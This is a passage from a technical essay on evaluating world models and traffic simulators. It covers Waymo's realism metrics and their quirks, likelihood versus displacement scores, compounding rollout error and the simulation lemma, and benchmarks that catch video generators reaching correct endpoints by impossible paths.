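| Simulator | ADE (metres) | minADE (metres) | Likelihood score |
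|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 7.92 | 7.92 | 0.287 |
| Wayformer, one future repeated 32 times | 6.82 | 6.82 | 0.338 |
| Wayformer, varied futures | 6.87 | 5.76 | 0.421 |
| MTR+++ | 2.13 | 1.68 | 0.608 |
| MVTE (winner) | 3.86 | 1.67 | 0.645 |
| Replay of the recorded future | 0 | 0 | 0.722 |

MTR+++ had a much lower ADE than the winner but a worse likelihood score. Both Wayformer rows use the same forecasting model, and making its predicted futures more varied improved the likelihood score but slightly worsened ADE. ADE penalizes variety, as the distance score did when the office robot chose its corridor at random.

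The likelihood score and minADE conflict most clearly on the original leaderboard, which Wang, Zhao and Yi (2023) reproduce in *Multiverse Transformer*, their report on the winning entry. QCNeXt had the lowest minADE, 1.08 metres, but a likelihood score of only 0.392. The winner scored 0.517 with a minADE of 1.68 metres. QCNeXt had the best score for linear speed, but it got 0.36 on road departures against the winner's 0.64, and 0.20 on angular acceleration against 0.48. Since minADE measures only the closest rollout, the other 31 can leave the road without affecting it. Still, Montali and colleagues found that entries with a lower minADE tended to have better likelihood scores, and found no such trend for ADE.

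A minADE can also combine paths from different sampled futures. In *Hi-FLoop*, Fan and Han (2026) report a minADE of 0.875 metres over eight seconds when they choose the closest of eight futures separately for each road user. When they instead choose one future for the whole scene, the one with the lowest final error, the ADE is 2.05 metres and the FDE is 6.38 metres.

Displacement error is more useful when there is a particular path to follow. *ECoSim* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses minADE to measure how closely simulated cars follow a sketched route, and the Waymo score to measure realism.

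### The current version and its critics

The current metric dates from 2025. According to Waymo, it adds running a red light as a tenth feature and measures time to collision only for vehicles. The method now permits histograms or kernel density estimates, which replace each sample with a smooth bump. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, reached first place with a score of 0.7858 by using the metric as the training reward. A model trained this way may have learned the metric's quirks as well as better driving, so its score is weaker evidence of realism.

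Cornelisse examines those scoring quirks in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. Collisions and road departures now each carry 25% of the score's weight, and each counts at most once per rollout. Cornelisse started from a replay that scored 0.82 and added one collision to every rollout, which lowered the score to 0.57. Adding a collision at every step of a single rollout barely changed the score.

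Cornelisse also found that 4.2% of recorded trajectories in a sample of 5,000 scenes contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, and attributes nearly all the collisions to labelling errors. An exact replay of the recordings scored 0.82, while a replay with all these events removed scored 0.72. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites this gap as a reason to treat the Waymo score as complementary and to rely mainly on the share of physically valid scenes. The gap probably exaggerates the penalty for safe driving, because the exact replay has the false collisions in the right scenes and no simulator could fully predict where they occur.

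A less obvious problem is that the total averages likelihoods across scenes, not log-likelihoods. Suppose a scene has one car, which leaves the road 10% of the time, and a simulator gives this a probability $r$. The expected feature score is highest at $r = 0$, because averaging likelihoods gives the improper score from the previous section. Taking the geometric mean over several road users moves the best $r$ closer to the true value. With two such cars, behaving independently, the best $r$ is about 1%. With eight it is 7.5%, and it approaches the correct 10% as the number of cars grows.

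Rare events also cause problems for related scores. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) reports that a likelihood score for the number of vehicles entering a scene was highest for scenes that no vehicle entered. It replaces that score with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two histograms by averaging their KL divergences from their midpoint. This divergence stays finite even when one histogram has empty bins, but it needs a histogram of real outcomes, and each recorded scene provides only one outcome.

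### Hidden states and deterministic code

Some world models include hidden states, such as the contents of a room that the agent hasn't entered. The probability of an observation is then an average over all possible hidden states. A particle filter approximates this average with a limited number of guesses at the hidden state, called particles.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse et al., 2026) uses a particle filter to score world models that a language model writes as code. Its system, Pinductor, draws ten possible starting states, called particles, from the program's initial distribution. For each recorded action, it moves every particle forward with the program's transition rule and predicts what the agent would see. It then weights the particles by how well these predictions match the real observation and draws a new set of particles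 in proportion to those weights.

The observation code is usually deterministic, so a prediction with one wrong grid cell would give the real observation a probability of zero. Pinductor softens it:

$$O(o \mid s) \propto \exp\big(-d(\hat o, o)/\kappa\big),$$

where $\hat o$ is the predicted observation, $o$ the real one, and $d$ a distance that the researchers write by hand. In their grid worlds, predicting that the agent faces the wrong way adds 1 to the distance. With $\kappa = 0.2$, that costs 5 nats. With $\kappa = 1$, which they use for a block-stacking game, one unit of distance costs 1 nat. The size of the penalty therefore depends on the researchers' settings as well as on the model's mistakes.

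Evaluators can turn any single prediction into a distribution in the same way, such as with the fixed-noise Gaussian from the previous section. They should choose the Gaussian's width using separate data, because choosing it on the test data would make the model look better than it is.

Pinductor's score also differs from the usual particle estimate of likelihood. With $K$ particles, softened likelihoods $O_i$ and weights $w_i = O_i/\sum_j O_j$, the two quantities for one step are

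$$\underbrace{\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} O_i\Big)}_{\text{usual estimate}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \log O_i}_{\text{Pinductor}}.$$

Suppose one particle in ten predicts the observation exactly, so its $O_i$ is 1, and the other nine are off by one unit, so each has an $O_i$ of $e^{-5}$. The usual estimate is −2.24 nats, close to the logarithm of one tenth. Pinductor's score is −0.29, because it averages after the weights have shifted to the particle that predicted correctly. The difference is the KL divergence of the shifted weights from equal weights, so Pinductor's score is never lower than the usual estimate. A program can therefore score well if any of its hidden histories fits the observation, even if it gave that history a low probability.

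Six and colleagues use their score only to rank candidate programs and acknowledge that it does not estimate the log marginal likelihood. They note that particles tend to collapse onto a few states as the hidden state gets larger. They set a floor of −100 on each trajectory's score so that one such failure does not dominate the average.

### Ranking the real next state against decoys

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, build a world model called OneLife, with one function that generates a next state and another that returns the probability of a proposed next state. The model consists of small laws written in code, each with a condition and an effect, such as how a zombie moves when the player is near. For each attribute of the state, OneLife multiplies the probabilities from all the laws that apply, each raised to a learned power, and rescales the results to sum to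 1. It then multiplies across attributes to get the probability of the whole state.

A model that can both generate and score states can be tested in two ways in Crafter-OO, a version of the survival game Crafter. To test generation, the evaluator counts the edits needed to turn the generated state into the real one. To test scoring, the evaluator mixes the real next state with 6 to 10 decoys that break the game's rules, such as a tool made without the required materials, and ranks all of the states by the model's probabilities. Rank@1 is how often the real state comes first. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of one divided by the real state's position, so positions of 1, 2 and 4 give an MRR of 0.58.

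| Model | Rank@1 | MRR | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder, a deterministic program | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, weighted by an earlier method | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife without learned weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

The two tests gave conflicting results. WorldCoder generated much better states than the random model but was worse at ranking states. Learning the weights improved OneLife's ranking but made its generated states very slightly worse. Even the best model ranked the real state first less than a fifth of the time.

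Ranking uses only the order of the candidates' scores, so it is unaffected by a change of units, which multiplies every candidate's density by the same factor, or by a missing normalizing constant that all candidates share. But a model that gives the real state 51% against one decoy gets the same credit as a model that gives it 99%. The result also depends on the decoys. If every decoy shows a zombie teleporting, a model can reject them all and still be badly wrong about which legal move the zombie makes.

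### Traps, remedies and their costs

If any event in a path has an estimated probability of zero, the log loss of the whole path is infinite. Zeros are common in estimates from few rollouts. If a correct model gives an event a 1% chance, the event will be missing from all 32 rollouts 72% of the time. To avoid zeros, Montali and colleagues add 0.1 to the count in every bin. If the recording contains a collision but no rollout does, the estimated probability is then 0.1/32.2, and the loss is 5.8 nats. Adding 1 instead would have made the loss 3.5 nats. The loss for an unseen event thus depends mostly on the constant and the number of rollouts, so the score cannot distinguish a model that gives the event a small probability from one that gives it zero.

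More rollouts improve the estimate, but a poor simulator needs more of them. Ahmadi and colleagues show that, if time steps are independent, the number of rollouts is effectively divided by $\sum_k \alpha_k^2/q_k$ for the worst feature, where $\alpha_k$ is the recorded share of bin $k$ and $q_k$ is the simulator's. If a car spends half its time in each of two bins, and the simulator gives them 5% and 95%, the divisor is 5.3 and the 32 rollouts are only as informative as about six.

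Converting metres to centimetres changes a density's value. Fixed bins avoid this by turning densities into probabilities, but the score then depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, every simulator would score 1. Binning also ignores differences between values in the same bin, while a tiny change that crosses a bin edge can alter the likelihood sharply, as Cornelisse observed for the distance to the nearest object.

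Small improvements in irrelevant detail can outweigh a serious error in predicting what the robot does. A color frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. A model that predicts each number 0.0001 nats better than another model gains about 20 nats per frame, more than the 13.8 nats it would lose by assigning a probability of one in a million to the turn the robot actually made. Scoring only selected features solves this problem, but errors in the other features then don't affect the score.

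Scoring the features separately also loses the relationships between them. Suppose real cars drive fast when the gap ahead is long and slowly when it is short, half the time each, and a simulator does the reverse. Its histograms for speed and for distance are both correct. Time to collision would reveal the error because it combines speed and distance, but most pairs of features have no such combined measure. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) calls the Waymo total a tractable approximation to trajectory likelihood. The approximation is loose because it discards the order of events and most of the dependence between features. The guarantees that follow from a small path divergence do not apply to it.

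Longer paths have lower likelihoods. If every step has a probability of 0.5, an 80-step path has a likelihood of about $10^{-24}$. Dividing the log loss by the number of steps makes paths of different lengths comparable, but it also gives rare mistakes little weight. In the earlier 100-step trip, where the model gave the turn a probability of one in a million and every other step 0.99, the geometric mean is still 0.86. Reporting the total or the worst step alongside the average helps correct for this, although the worst step is noisy and tends to get worse on longer paths.

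When the world is random, even a perfect model has an expected log loss equal to the world's entropy, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. Comparing two models on the same recordings cancels the entropy, but doesn't show how much either could improve. Waymo's replay provides a reference point. For the reason given in the four-step example, no simulator can beat its score under fixed histograms by more than a trace due to smoothing. But the replay contains the future, which a simulator has to predict from one second of history. The best score a simulator could reach is therefore lower by an unknown amount, so a gap below the replay may reflect the randomness of traffic instead of faults in the simulator.

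In an artificial environment, the evaluator can measure the floor by running the real dynamics from the same state many times and estimating the entropy of the resulting trajectories. Crafter-OO would allow this because its true transition program is available. This isn't possible with recorded traffic, because each history happened only once.

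## Why do small errors grow over a rollout, and which scores show it?

Waymo's competition makes each simulator run for eight seconds on its own output, whereas the chain-rule likelihood is computed by giving the model the real history at every step, which is called teacher forcing. In a free rollout, a mistake at one step becomes part of the input to the next, so errors compound, and a model that is almost perfect one step ahead can be badly wrong after fifty. Although a teacher-forced model never has to work from its own mistakes, the sum of its losses over all steps often reveals compounding error, while the average loss per step does not.

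### How far a rollout can drift

Take a world with no randomness, whose next state depends only on the current state and action. Let $f$ be its real dynamics and $\hat f$ the model's. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most $e$ from any state. Suppose also that the world has sensitivity $L$, meaning that if two states are a distance $d$ apart, the same action leaves them at most $Ld$ apart. If $d_t$ is the distance between the predicted and real states after $t$ steps, the triangle inequality gives

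$$d_{t+1} \le \underbrace{\lVert \hat f(\hat s_t,a_t)-f(\hat s_t,a_t)\rVert}_{\text{new error, at most } e} + \underbrace{\lVert f(\hat s_t,a_t)-f(s_t,a_t)\rVert}_{\text{earlier errors, at most } L d_t}.$$

The rollout starts from the correct state, so $d_0 = 0$. Applying the inequality $K$ times gives

$$d_K \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{K-1}).$$

For a one-step error of 0.01 metres, the limits in metres are:

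| Sensitivity | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 0.9$ | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $L = 1$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| $L = 1.1$ | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When $L$ is below 1, the world's dynamics shrink old errors. For example, a marble in a bowl settles at the bottom wherever it starts. At $L = 1$, the errors add up. Above 1, each error also grows over time, as it would when predicting the fall of a pencil balanced on its tip. These are worst cases. A real rollout often has much smaller errors, because errors in opposite directions can cancel and most systems are sensitive only in some states.

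Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same bound for random dynamics. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They use it because it accounts for how far apart outcomes are. In an example similar to theirs, a robot moves 1 metre left or right at random and the model predicts 1.01 metres either way. The two distributions have no outcome in common, so the total variation distance is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01 metres.

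In their theorem, $L$ can be the sensitivity of the world or of the model, whichever is smaller. Using the model's sensitivity is more useful to an evaluator because the new error at each step is then the model's error at the *real* state, which is what a teacher-forced test measures. A teacher-forced error therefore bounds the rollout error only when combined with the model's sensitivity. Restricting that sensitivity during training, as Asadi and colleagues do, limits how fast errors can grow. But if the world's sensitivity is 1.1, a model held to 0.9 can't match it everywhere, and its one-step error will be larger.

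### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning has a similar result about reward instead of distance. It is called the simulation lemma, and Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for one policy that runs both in the real world and in the model. Each step pays between 0 and 1, and rewards shrink by a factor $\gamma$ per step of delay. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest sum of absolute differences between the real and predicted next-state probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. If the model's rewards are correct, the real value $V$ of the policy and the predicted value $\hat V$ satisfy

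$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as a horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps and the largest possible value is also 100. The horizon appears squared because a longer one gives the model more steps in which to make errors and also increases the total reward those errors can affect.

Suppose the model misplaces 1% of the probability at every step, so that $\epsilon = 0.02$. The lemma then permits an error of 99 out of 100, which is almost no guarantee. Lobel and Parr show that the usual proof overcounts, because it lets the model misplace a fresh 1% at every step even when there is no correct probability left to misplace. They track the overlap between the real and predicted distributions instead. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so after 100 steps at least $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, remains. Their bound on the value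 error is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon/2)},$$

which is about 50 in this example. No better bound is possible, because a simple case reaches it. The real world pays 1 at every step forever, while the model gives a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that pays nothing and has no exit.

### Is accumulation to blame?

Jiang finds the simulation lemma reassuring. If the total reward has a fixed upper limit, only one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ remains, so the error bound grows linearly with the horizon. In general, methods that learn from single transitions can't do better than this. For planning, popular methods that learn no world model often have error bounds that grow with the square of the horizon. Yet in practice, world models have the bad reputation for compounding errors.

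Jiang's explanation is that the lemma requires the one-step error to be small in total variation distance, which the distance losses common in deep reinforcement learning don't generally ensure. A predicted camera frame can be very close to the real frame and still be one that no real camera would produce. Jiang cites a 2017 paper by Erik Talvitie in which pixel-based models generated configurations that were impossible in the real system, and their errors often accumulated badly.

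This can happen with the office robot, because squared error favors a prediction midway between its two corridors, inside the wall. The training data contain no robots inside walls, so they don't constrain what the model predicts next. Even if the limit $e$ held at every real state, we don't know whether it holds at this one.

Distance is still a reasonable loss if nearby states lead to similar rewards, because a small error in distance then causes only a small error in value. Jiang gives the example of linear control problems, where squared error works in theory and in practice.

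Other papers suggest related causes. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the squared growth mainly to minimizing prediction loss without constraining the model, and describes limiting the model's sensitivity as one way to reduce this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues attribute error amplification to candidate models that can't represent the truth. A deterministic model of a random world has both problems, since its loss is a distance and it can't represent the randomness. Jiang offers the argument as one possible explanation. Talvitie's results fit it but don't rule out the others.

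### A random walk with a small bias

If the model does output probabilities, we can use a simple example to test whether teacher forcing hides compounding. Suppose a robot's position changes at each step by a random amount from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has the right variance but adds a bias of 0.1 to every step. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and means $b$ apart is $b^2/2\sigma^2$, so the bias raises the expected loss by $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$ nats per step. The biased model's expected loss is then 1.424 nats per step, which looks excellent next to a perfect model's 1.419.

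Over 100 steps, the extra loss adds up to 0.5 nats. The real robot ends, on average, where it started, with a variance of 100. The model's rollouts have the same variance but end 10 units further along on average. The divergence between the two endpoint distributions is therefore

$$\frac{10^2}{2 \times 100} = 0.5 \text{ nats},$$

which is exactly the sum of the teacher-forced losses. This is a serious error. The real robot has a 16% chance of ending more than 10 units ahead of its start, and the model puts that chance at 50%.

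The sum equals the endpoint divergence here because a constant bias doesn't change the distribution of paths between a given start and a given end. In other cases the sum can be larger than the endpoint divergence but never smaller, however much the errors compound. Dividing the sum by the number of steps makes the problem look negligible.

The sum is also noisy. The biased model's extra loss on a single trip, compared with an unbiased model, averages 0.5 nats, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. An evaluator therefore needs about 16 trips before the average difference is two standard errors from zero.

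The comparison changes if the world shrinks or magnifies errors. Suppose the real world and the model both multiply the position by $L$ before adding the random step:

| | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path divergence over 100 steps | 0.5 nats | 0.5 nats | 0.5 nats |
| Average endpoint error | 1.0 | 10 | 13,800 |
| Real spread of endpoints (standard deviation) | 2.3 | 10 | 30,100 |
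| Endpoint divergence | 0.10 nats | 0.5 nats | 0.11 nats |

With $L = 1.1$, the model's average endpoint is off by thousands of units, but the real endpoints are so spread out that the two distributions overlap more than with $L = 1$. The path divergence is the same in all three cases. It limits errors in probability but not in distance, so an evaluator who needs the error in metres has to measure it directly.

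### Where adding up the losses doesn't help

Like the earlier guarantees, the sum covers only the actions in the test data. If the model has the 0.1 bias only at high speed and every recorded trip was slow, its extra loss on that data is zero, but its rollouts will drift by 10 units in 100 steps when a planner chooses high speed. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a planner can prefer the wrong action even when the usual prediction metrics look acceptable. It cites an earlier study, *Objective Mismatch*, which found that a model's one-step likelihood need not correlate with how well an agent performs when using the model.

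In a closed-loop rollout, wrong predicted states also lead to wrong actions. In *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues (2020) tested a one-step model of a cart that balances a pole. Its prediction error was larger when the controller recomputed its action at each step of the rollout.

Teacher forcing also never gives the model a wrong history. Two models that agree on every real history and differ only when the robot is inside a wall therefore have the same likelihood on every recorded trip. But once a rollout enters a wall, one model may return the robot to the corridor while the other sends it through the rest of the building. By Pinsker's inequality, a small path divergence limits how often rollouts with the recorded actions enter walls, but not how far the robot goes afterwards.

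An evaluator can test whether a model recovers from errors by planting one. For world models that predict text, *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) inserts a false fact into the model's internal state and tracks its effect. The false fact persisted in a recursive rollout, but its effect faded in a version that reasons through the intermediate steps without feeding predicted states back into the model. This non-recursive version was also more accurate at long horizons when both versions had the same base model, data and training recipe. Other models also avoid recursion, such as the one in *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), which processes the whole action sequence in a single pass.

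### What a curve over horizons adds

Plotting the error at each step of free rollouts shows compounding directly. For example, two models could have errors that reach the bound. Model A has a one-step error of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 1, while Model B has a one-step error of only 0.00043 but a sensitivity of 1.1.

| | One step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
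| Model B | 0.00043 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 59 |

B's one-step error is 23 times smaller than A's, and the two models have equal endpoint scores at step 50. The curve shows that a planner looking 10 steps ahead should use B and one looking 100 steps ahead should use A. It also shows how far ahead a given model is worth using, which matters because *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists keeping rollouts short as one remedy.

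*SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on world models for quadrotor drones, divides the rollout error at each horizon by the teacher-forced error at the same horizon. This compounding ratio isolates the effect of feeding the model its own predictions, and a value above 1 means that doing so increased the error. The paper's model, which predicts in a learned code, had a lower long-horizon ratio than a baseline that predicted the drone's state directly, and it added less new error at nearly every step. The ratio can mislead without the underlying errors, because worse one-step prediction also lowers it. A rollout error of 10 with a one-step error of 0.1 gives a ratio of 100, while a rollout error of 20 with a one-step error of 1 gives a ratio of only 20.

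### Measured curves

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, measured error growth in simple simulated worlds with no randomness, such as a ball on a string or a spinning top, along with some established games and robot tasks. They trained four kinds of model on the same randomly collected episodes. Each model received 10 real steps and then predicted the next 90 from its own output and the given actions. These are some of the mean squared errors, which are comparable within a column but not across columns:

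| Model | Spinning top | Circular motion | Steady rotation | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSSM (the recurrent network from DreamerV3) | 341.6 | 0.823 | 0.084 | 1,094.9 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.978 | 0.023 | 545.7 |
| MoSim (learns how fast the state changes) | 0.632 | 0.0012 | 0.00000013 | 2,683.9 |
| Diffusion Forcing (removes noise from sequences) | 2.32 | 0.018 | 0.0012 | 332.8 |

MoSim's error started low but grew exponentially with the horizon. The researchers suggest that MoSim corrects its errors poorly because it predicts each state from the previous one alone. It still had the lowest 90-step error in all three physics columns because its initial error was so small. Exponential error growth is therefore not enough to reject a model, but it is a reason not to use the model far beyond the tested horizon.

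The other three models had flatter curves, which isn't necessarily a good sign, since a model that always predicted the average position would also have a fairly flat curve. Li, Xia and colleagues suggest that the three models gradually lose information about the particular rollout and rely instead on general knowledge of the dynamics.

On the spinning-top task, the error fell at longer horizons, probably because the top comes to rest and is then easy to predict. This resembles the case of $L$ below 1, where earlier differences shrink over time. An endpoint score taken after the top had stopped would miss most of the error in predicting its wobble.

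For video models, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *PAN*, report curves over nine rounds. Each model starts from one image and receives a written instruction per round, such as "open the oven", and generates the next stretch of video from what it has produced so far. These are the consistency scores, out of 100:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|
| PAN | 87.0 | 69.9 |
| Cosmos-2 | 93.0 | 63.9 |
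| Wan-2.1 | 90.8 | 29.1 |
| Wan-2.2 | 89.8 | 30.8 |

Cosmos-2, a world model from NVIDIA, did best in the first round but fell below PAN by round 5. PAN's video decoder started as a copy of Wan-2.1, another model in the comparison, so PAN's stability must come from what its developers added, including further training, a persistent internal state and a smoother way of joining successive stretches of video.

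These scores come from a benchmark that Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *World Reasoning Arena*. They combine how well a video's content matches the instructions with how stable its visual style is, so a video could score well on both and still show physically wrong events. They don't measure distance from a real path, because no recording exists of what would have followed each instruction. The same institute built both PAN and the benchmark.

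The benchmark's headline score reduces each curve to a single number. With $s_t$ as the score in round $t$ of $k$, and $\lambda$ as a constant that sets the size of the penalty, it is

$$s_1 \exp\!\Big(-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}|s_t - s_1|\Big).$$

PAN gets 64.1 and Cosmos-2 gets 59.2. From these numbers alone, a user who needs only one or two rounds would pick PAN, although Cosmos-2 was better in the first round. Because the score uses an absolute value, a model would also lose points for improving after round 1. Liu and colleagues themselves call for future benchmarks to prioritize curves showing how quality declines with the horizon.

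Developers can train on such a curve as well as report it. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a one-step loss with a weighted sum of squared errors over several steps of free rollout. They also trained the model to estimate which states it could reach within a given number of steps. On Wall, one of their five image-based control tasks, success rose from 52.8% to 83.6%, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

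### Likelihood at every horizon

An evaluator can also plot likelihood against the horizon. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (Janner, 2023) describes an early example from work on the Trajectory Transformer, which predicts states, actions and rewards one number at a time, much as a language model predicts text. Janner chose not to report one-step likelihood because standard models often do very well on it but still predict poorly at long horizons.

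The test used a simulated humanoid. Janner sampled 1,000 trajectories from a fixed starting point and used them to estimate the model's distribution over states at each later step. The score at each step was the likelihood of the states in held-out real trajectories under that distribution. The Transformer sorts each number into bins, which limits its precision, so Janner also plotted the best likelihood any model with those bins could reach.

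The Transformer's likelihood fell much less over the rollout than that of an ensemble of conventional one-step networks, which Janner couldn't get to predict accurately for more than a few dozen steps. A version of the Transformer limited to one step of history did about as well when the full state was visible, so longer memory was not the main reason for the advantage. Memory mattered more when Janner hid each number in the state with 50% probability.

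In the random-walk example, this kind of curve would show the bias clearly. The divergence between the real and predicted positions after $t$ steps is $0.005t$ nats, so it rises linearly from 0.005 at step 1 to 0.5 at step 100.

However, each point on the curve is an endpoint score for a different horizon, and even all the points together don't determine the path. Suppose the office robot picks one of its two corridors at random and stays in it for 20 steps, while the model samples a new corridor at every step. At any single step, half the rollouts are in each corridor, just as in reality, so the whole curve is perfect. Yet almost every rollout jumps back and forth through the wall. Trajectory likelihood detects this error because the model gives a real trip a probability of $1/2^{20}$ instead of the true $1/2$, for a loss of 13.9 nats instead of 0.7.

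## How can a model reach the right endpoint by a wrong path?

A world model that moves the office robot back and forth through a wall can still place it correctly at the last step. That path is wrong because the real dynamics would not produce it from the same start and actions. A predicted path can differ from the recorded one and still be valid, for example when the robot picks between two corridors at random and the rollout takes the one the robot didn't.

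A path can also be physically possible and still be wrong. If the robot always steers into the left corridor, a predicted trip down the right corridor is wrong. Smooth motion doesn't show that a path is correct either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes frame-to-frame coherence in a video from consistency in the underlying world. A video of a mouse gliding steadily through a wall has only frame-to-frame coherence.

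Some models predict only paths that can occur but assign them the wrong probabilities. One example is the model that swapped the probabilities of the robot's 90% and 10% corridors. The robot sometimes takes each corridor, so no single rollout from that model would reveal the error.

### Four ways for an error to disappear

Many paths can lead to the same end state. Suppose a delivery robot has to travel four blocks east and four blocks north through a grid of streets. There are 70 shortest routes, and the robot's software always picks the same one. A model that assigns equal probability to all 70 will always predict the right destination, but will predict the right route only once in 70 rollouts on average. Its endpoint log loss is zero, while its path log loss is $\log 70$, or about 4.2 nats.

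Stable dynamics can erase earlier errors, as with the *SmallWorlds* top that comes to rest. Suppose a cup of coffee at 90°C is cooling in a room at 20°C. The difference between the two temperatures shrinks by 10% each minute, but the model predicts that it shrinks by 20%. After six minutes, the coffee is at 57°C and the model predicts 38°C. After an hour, the prediction is off by only about 0.1°C, because the speed of cooling has almost no effect on the final temperature.

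Opposite errors can also cancel. Suppose a tank holds 20 litres, and a pump adds 5 litres a minute for ten minutes and then removes 5 litres a minute for another ten. The model has learned a rate of 6 litres a minute in both directions. It predicts a peak of 80 litres instead of 70, but it correctly predicts that the tank will end with 20. The errors cancel only because the two periods are equally long. If the pump only fills the tank, the model's endpoint is wrong by 10 litres.

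Finally, the endpoint label may be too coarse. For example, an evaluator might record only whether a robot arm has put a full cup on a shelf. The model predicts that the arm will lift the cup smoothly and set it down upright, but the real arm tips the cup over on the way and leaves it lying in a puddle on the shelf. Both outcomes get the same label, so the prediction is scored as correct. A more detailed label would reveal the error, because the predicted final state is wrong as well as the path.

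A more detailed label wouldn't help with the coffee or the tank, because their final states are almost the same. It would help with the delivery robot only if the route left a trace. If the robot drew a line on the road as it went, a photograph of the last moment would show the whole route. Some of the benchmarks below make the final state record the path in this way.

### Evidence from video generators

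Most measurements of models reaching the right endpoint by a wrong path come from tests of video generators. These models produce a short clip from a starting image and a written instruction, and some researchers use them to simulate the world.

*V-ReasonBench* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, November 2025) describes two examples. In one video, a mouse in a maze reaches the cheese by passing through solid walls. In another, someone releases the leftmost ball of a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide. The row stays still when the motion should pass along it, yet the final arrangement of balls matches the correct answer. The researchers noticed these cases while designing their benchmark and don't report how often they occurred.

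*VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) measured how often video models reach the right endpoint by a wrong path. In an initial pilot, Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 each generated one video for each of 50 tasks from existing benchmarks, such as math problems and tracking a moving object. The last frame was correct on 66% of tasks for Veo 3.1 and 70% for Sora 2, but the whole video was correct on only 30% and 24%.

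If every video that passed as a whole also passed on its last frame, then 55% of Veo 3.1's videos that passed on the last frame had a faulty process, as did 66% of Sora 2's. With only 50 tasks, the gaps of 36 and 46 points between the last-frame and whole-video pass rates are uncertain by about 14 points either way, but they are much too large to be due to chance.

The full benchmark has 309 items in 16 tasks, including mazes, chess problems, rolling dice and physics experiments. GPT-5 judges frames taken from each video at regular intervals. A video meets the outcome condition if at least one of these frames satisfies the goal, and it meets the process condition if every frame obeys the task's constraints. It counts as correct only if it meets both. These are the results for five of the six generators, at one frame per second:

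| Generator | Outcome condition met | Both conditions met | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 56.1% | 20.3% | 35.8 |
| Sora 2 | 47.0% | 23.3% | 23.7 |
| Wan 2.6 | 42.6% | 18.6% | 24.0 |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 41.1% | 9.5% | 31.6 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 27.5% | 8.1% | 19.4 |

Judging by the outcome alone would put Veo 3.1 ahead of Sora 2, but Sora 2 is ahead once the process counts.

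The outcome condition is looser than the pilot's last-frame test, since a video can satisfy it halfway through and then move away from the goal. Li and colleagues found that generators often do this on short tasks. A chess move may take one or two seconds, but the video has a fixed length, and the generator keeps changing the board after the move is complete. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from errors made after reaching the goal rather than before.

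The results also depend on how many frames the judge sees. A fault that lasts a quarter of a second has a 25% chance of being sampled at one frame per second and a 50% chance at two. When the sampling rate rose from 0.5 to 2 frames per second, the share of videos that met both conditions fell from 28.2% to 15.4% for Veo 3.1 and from 28.0% to 21.9% for Sora 2. A higher rate might reveal more faults.

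### Later benchmarks and generators

In May 2026, *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues) tested video generators by asking questions about their videos. The benchmark has 436 cases with five to seven questions each. Some questions are static, about content such as the state of an object or the color of a detail, and others are dynamic, about the order of events or their causes. The reasoning gap is the average score on the static questions minus the average on the dynamic ones.

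For example, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 was right on 56.3% of questions about facts and 39.0% of those about details, for a static average of 47.7%. It was right on 31.7% of questions about order and 36.6% of those about causes, for a dynamic average of 34.2%, a gap of 13.5 points. The average gap across five closed systems, one of them tested at two video lengths, was 11.3 points when the judge saw four frames per second.

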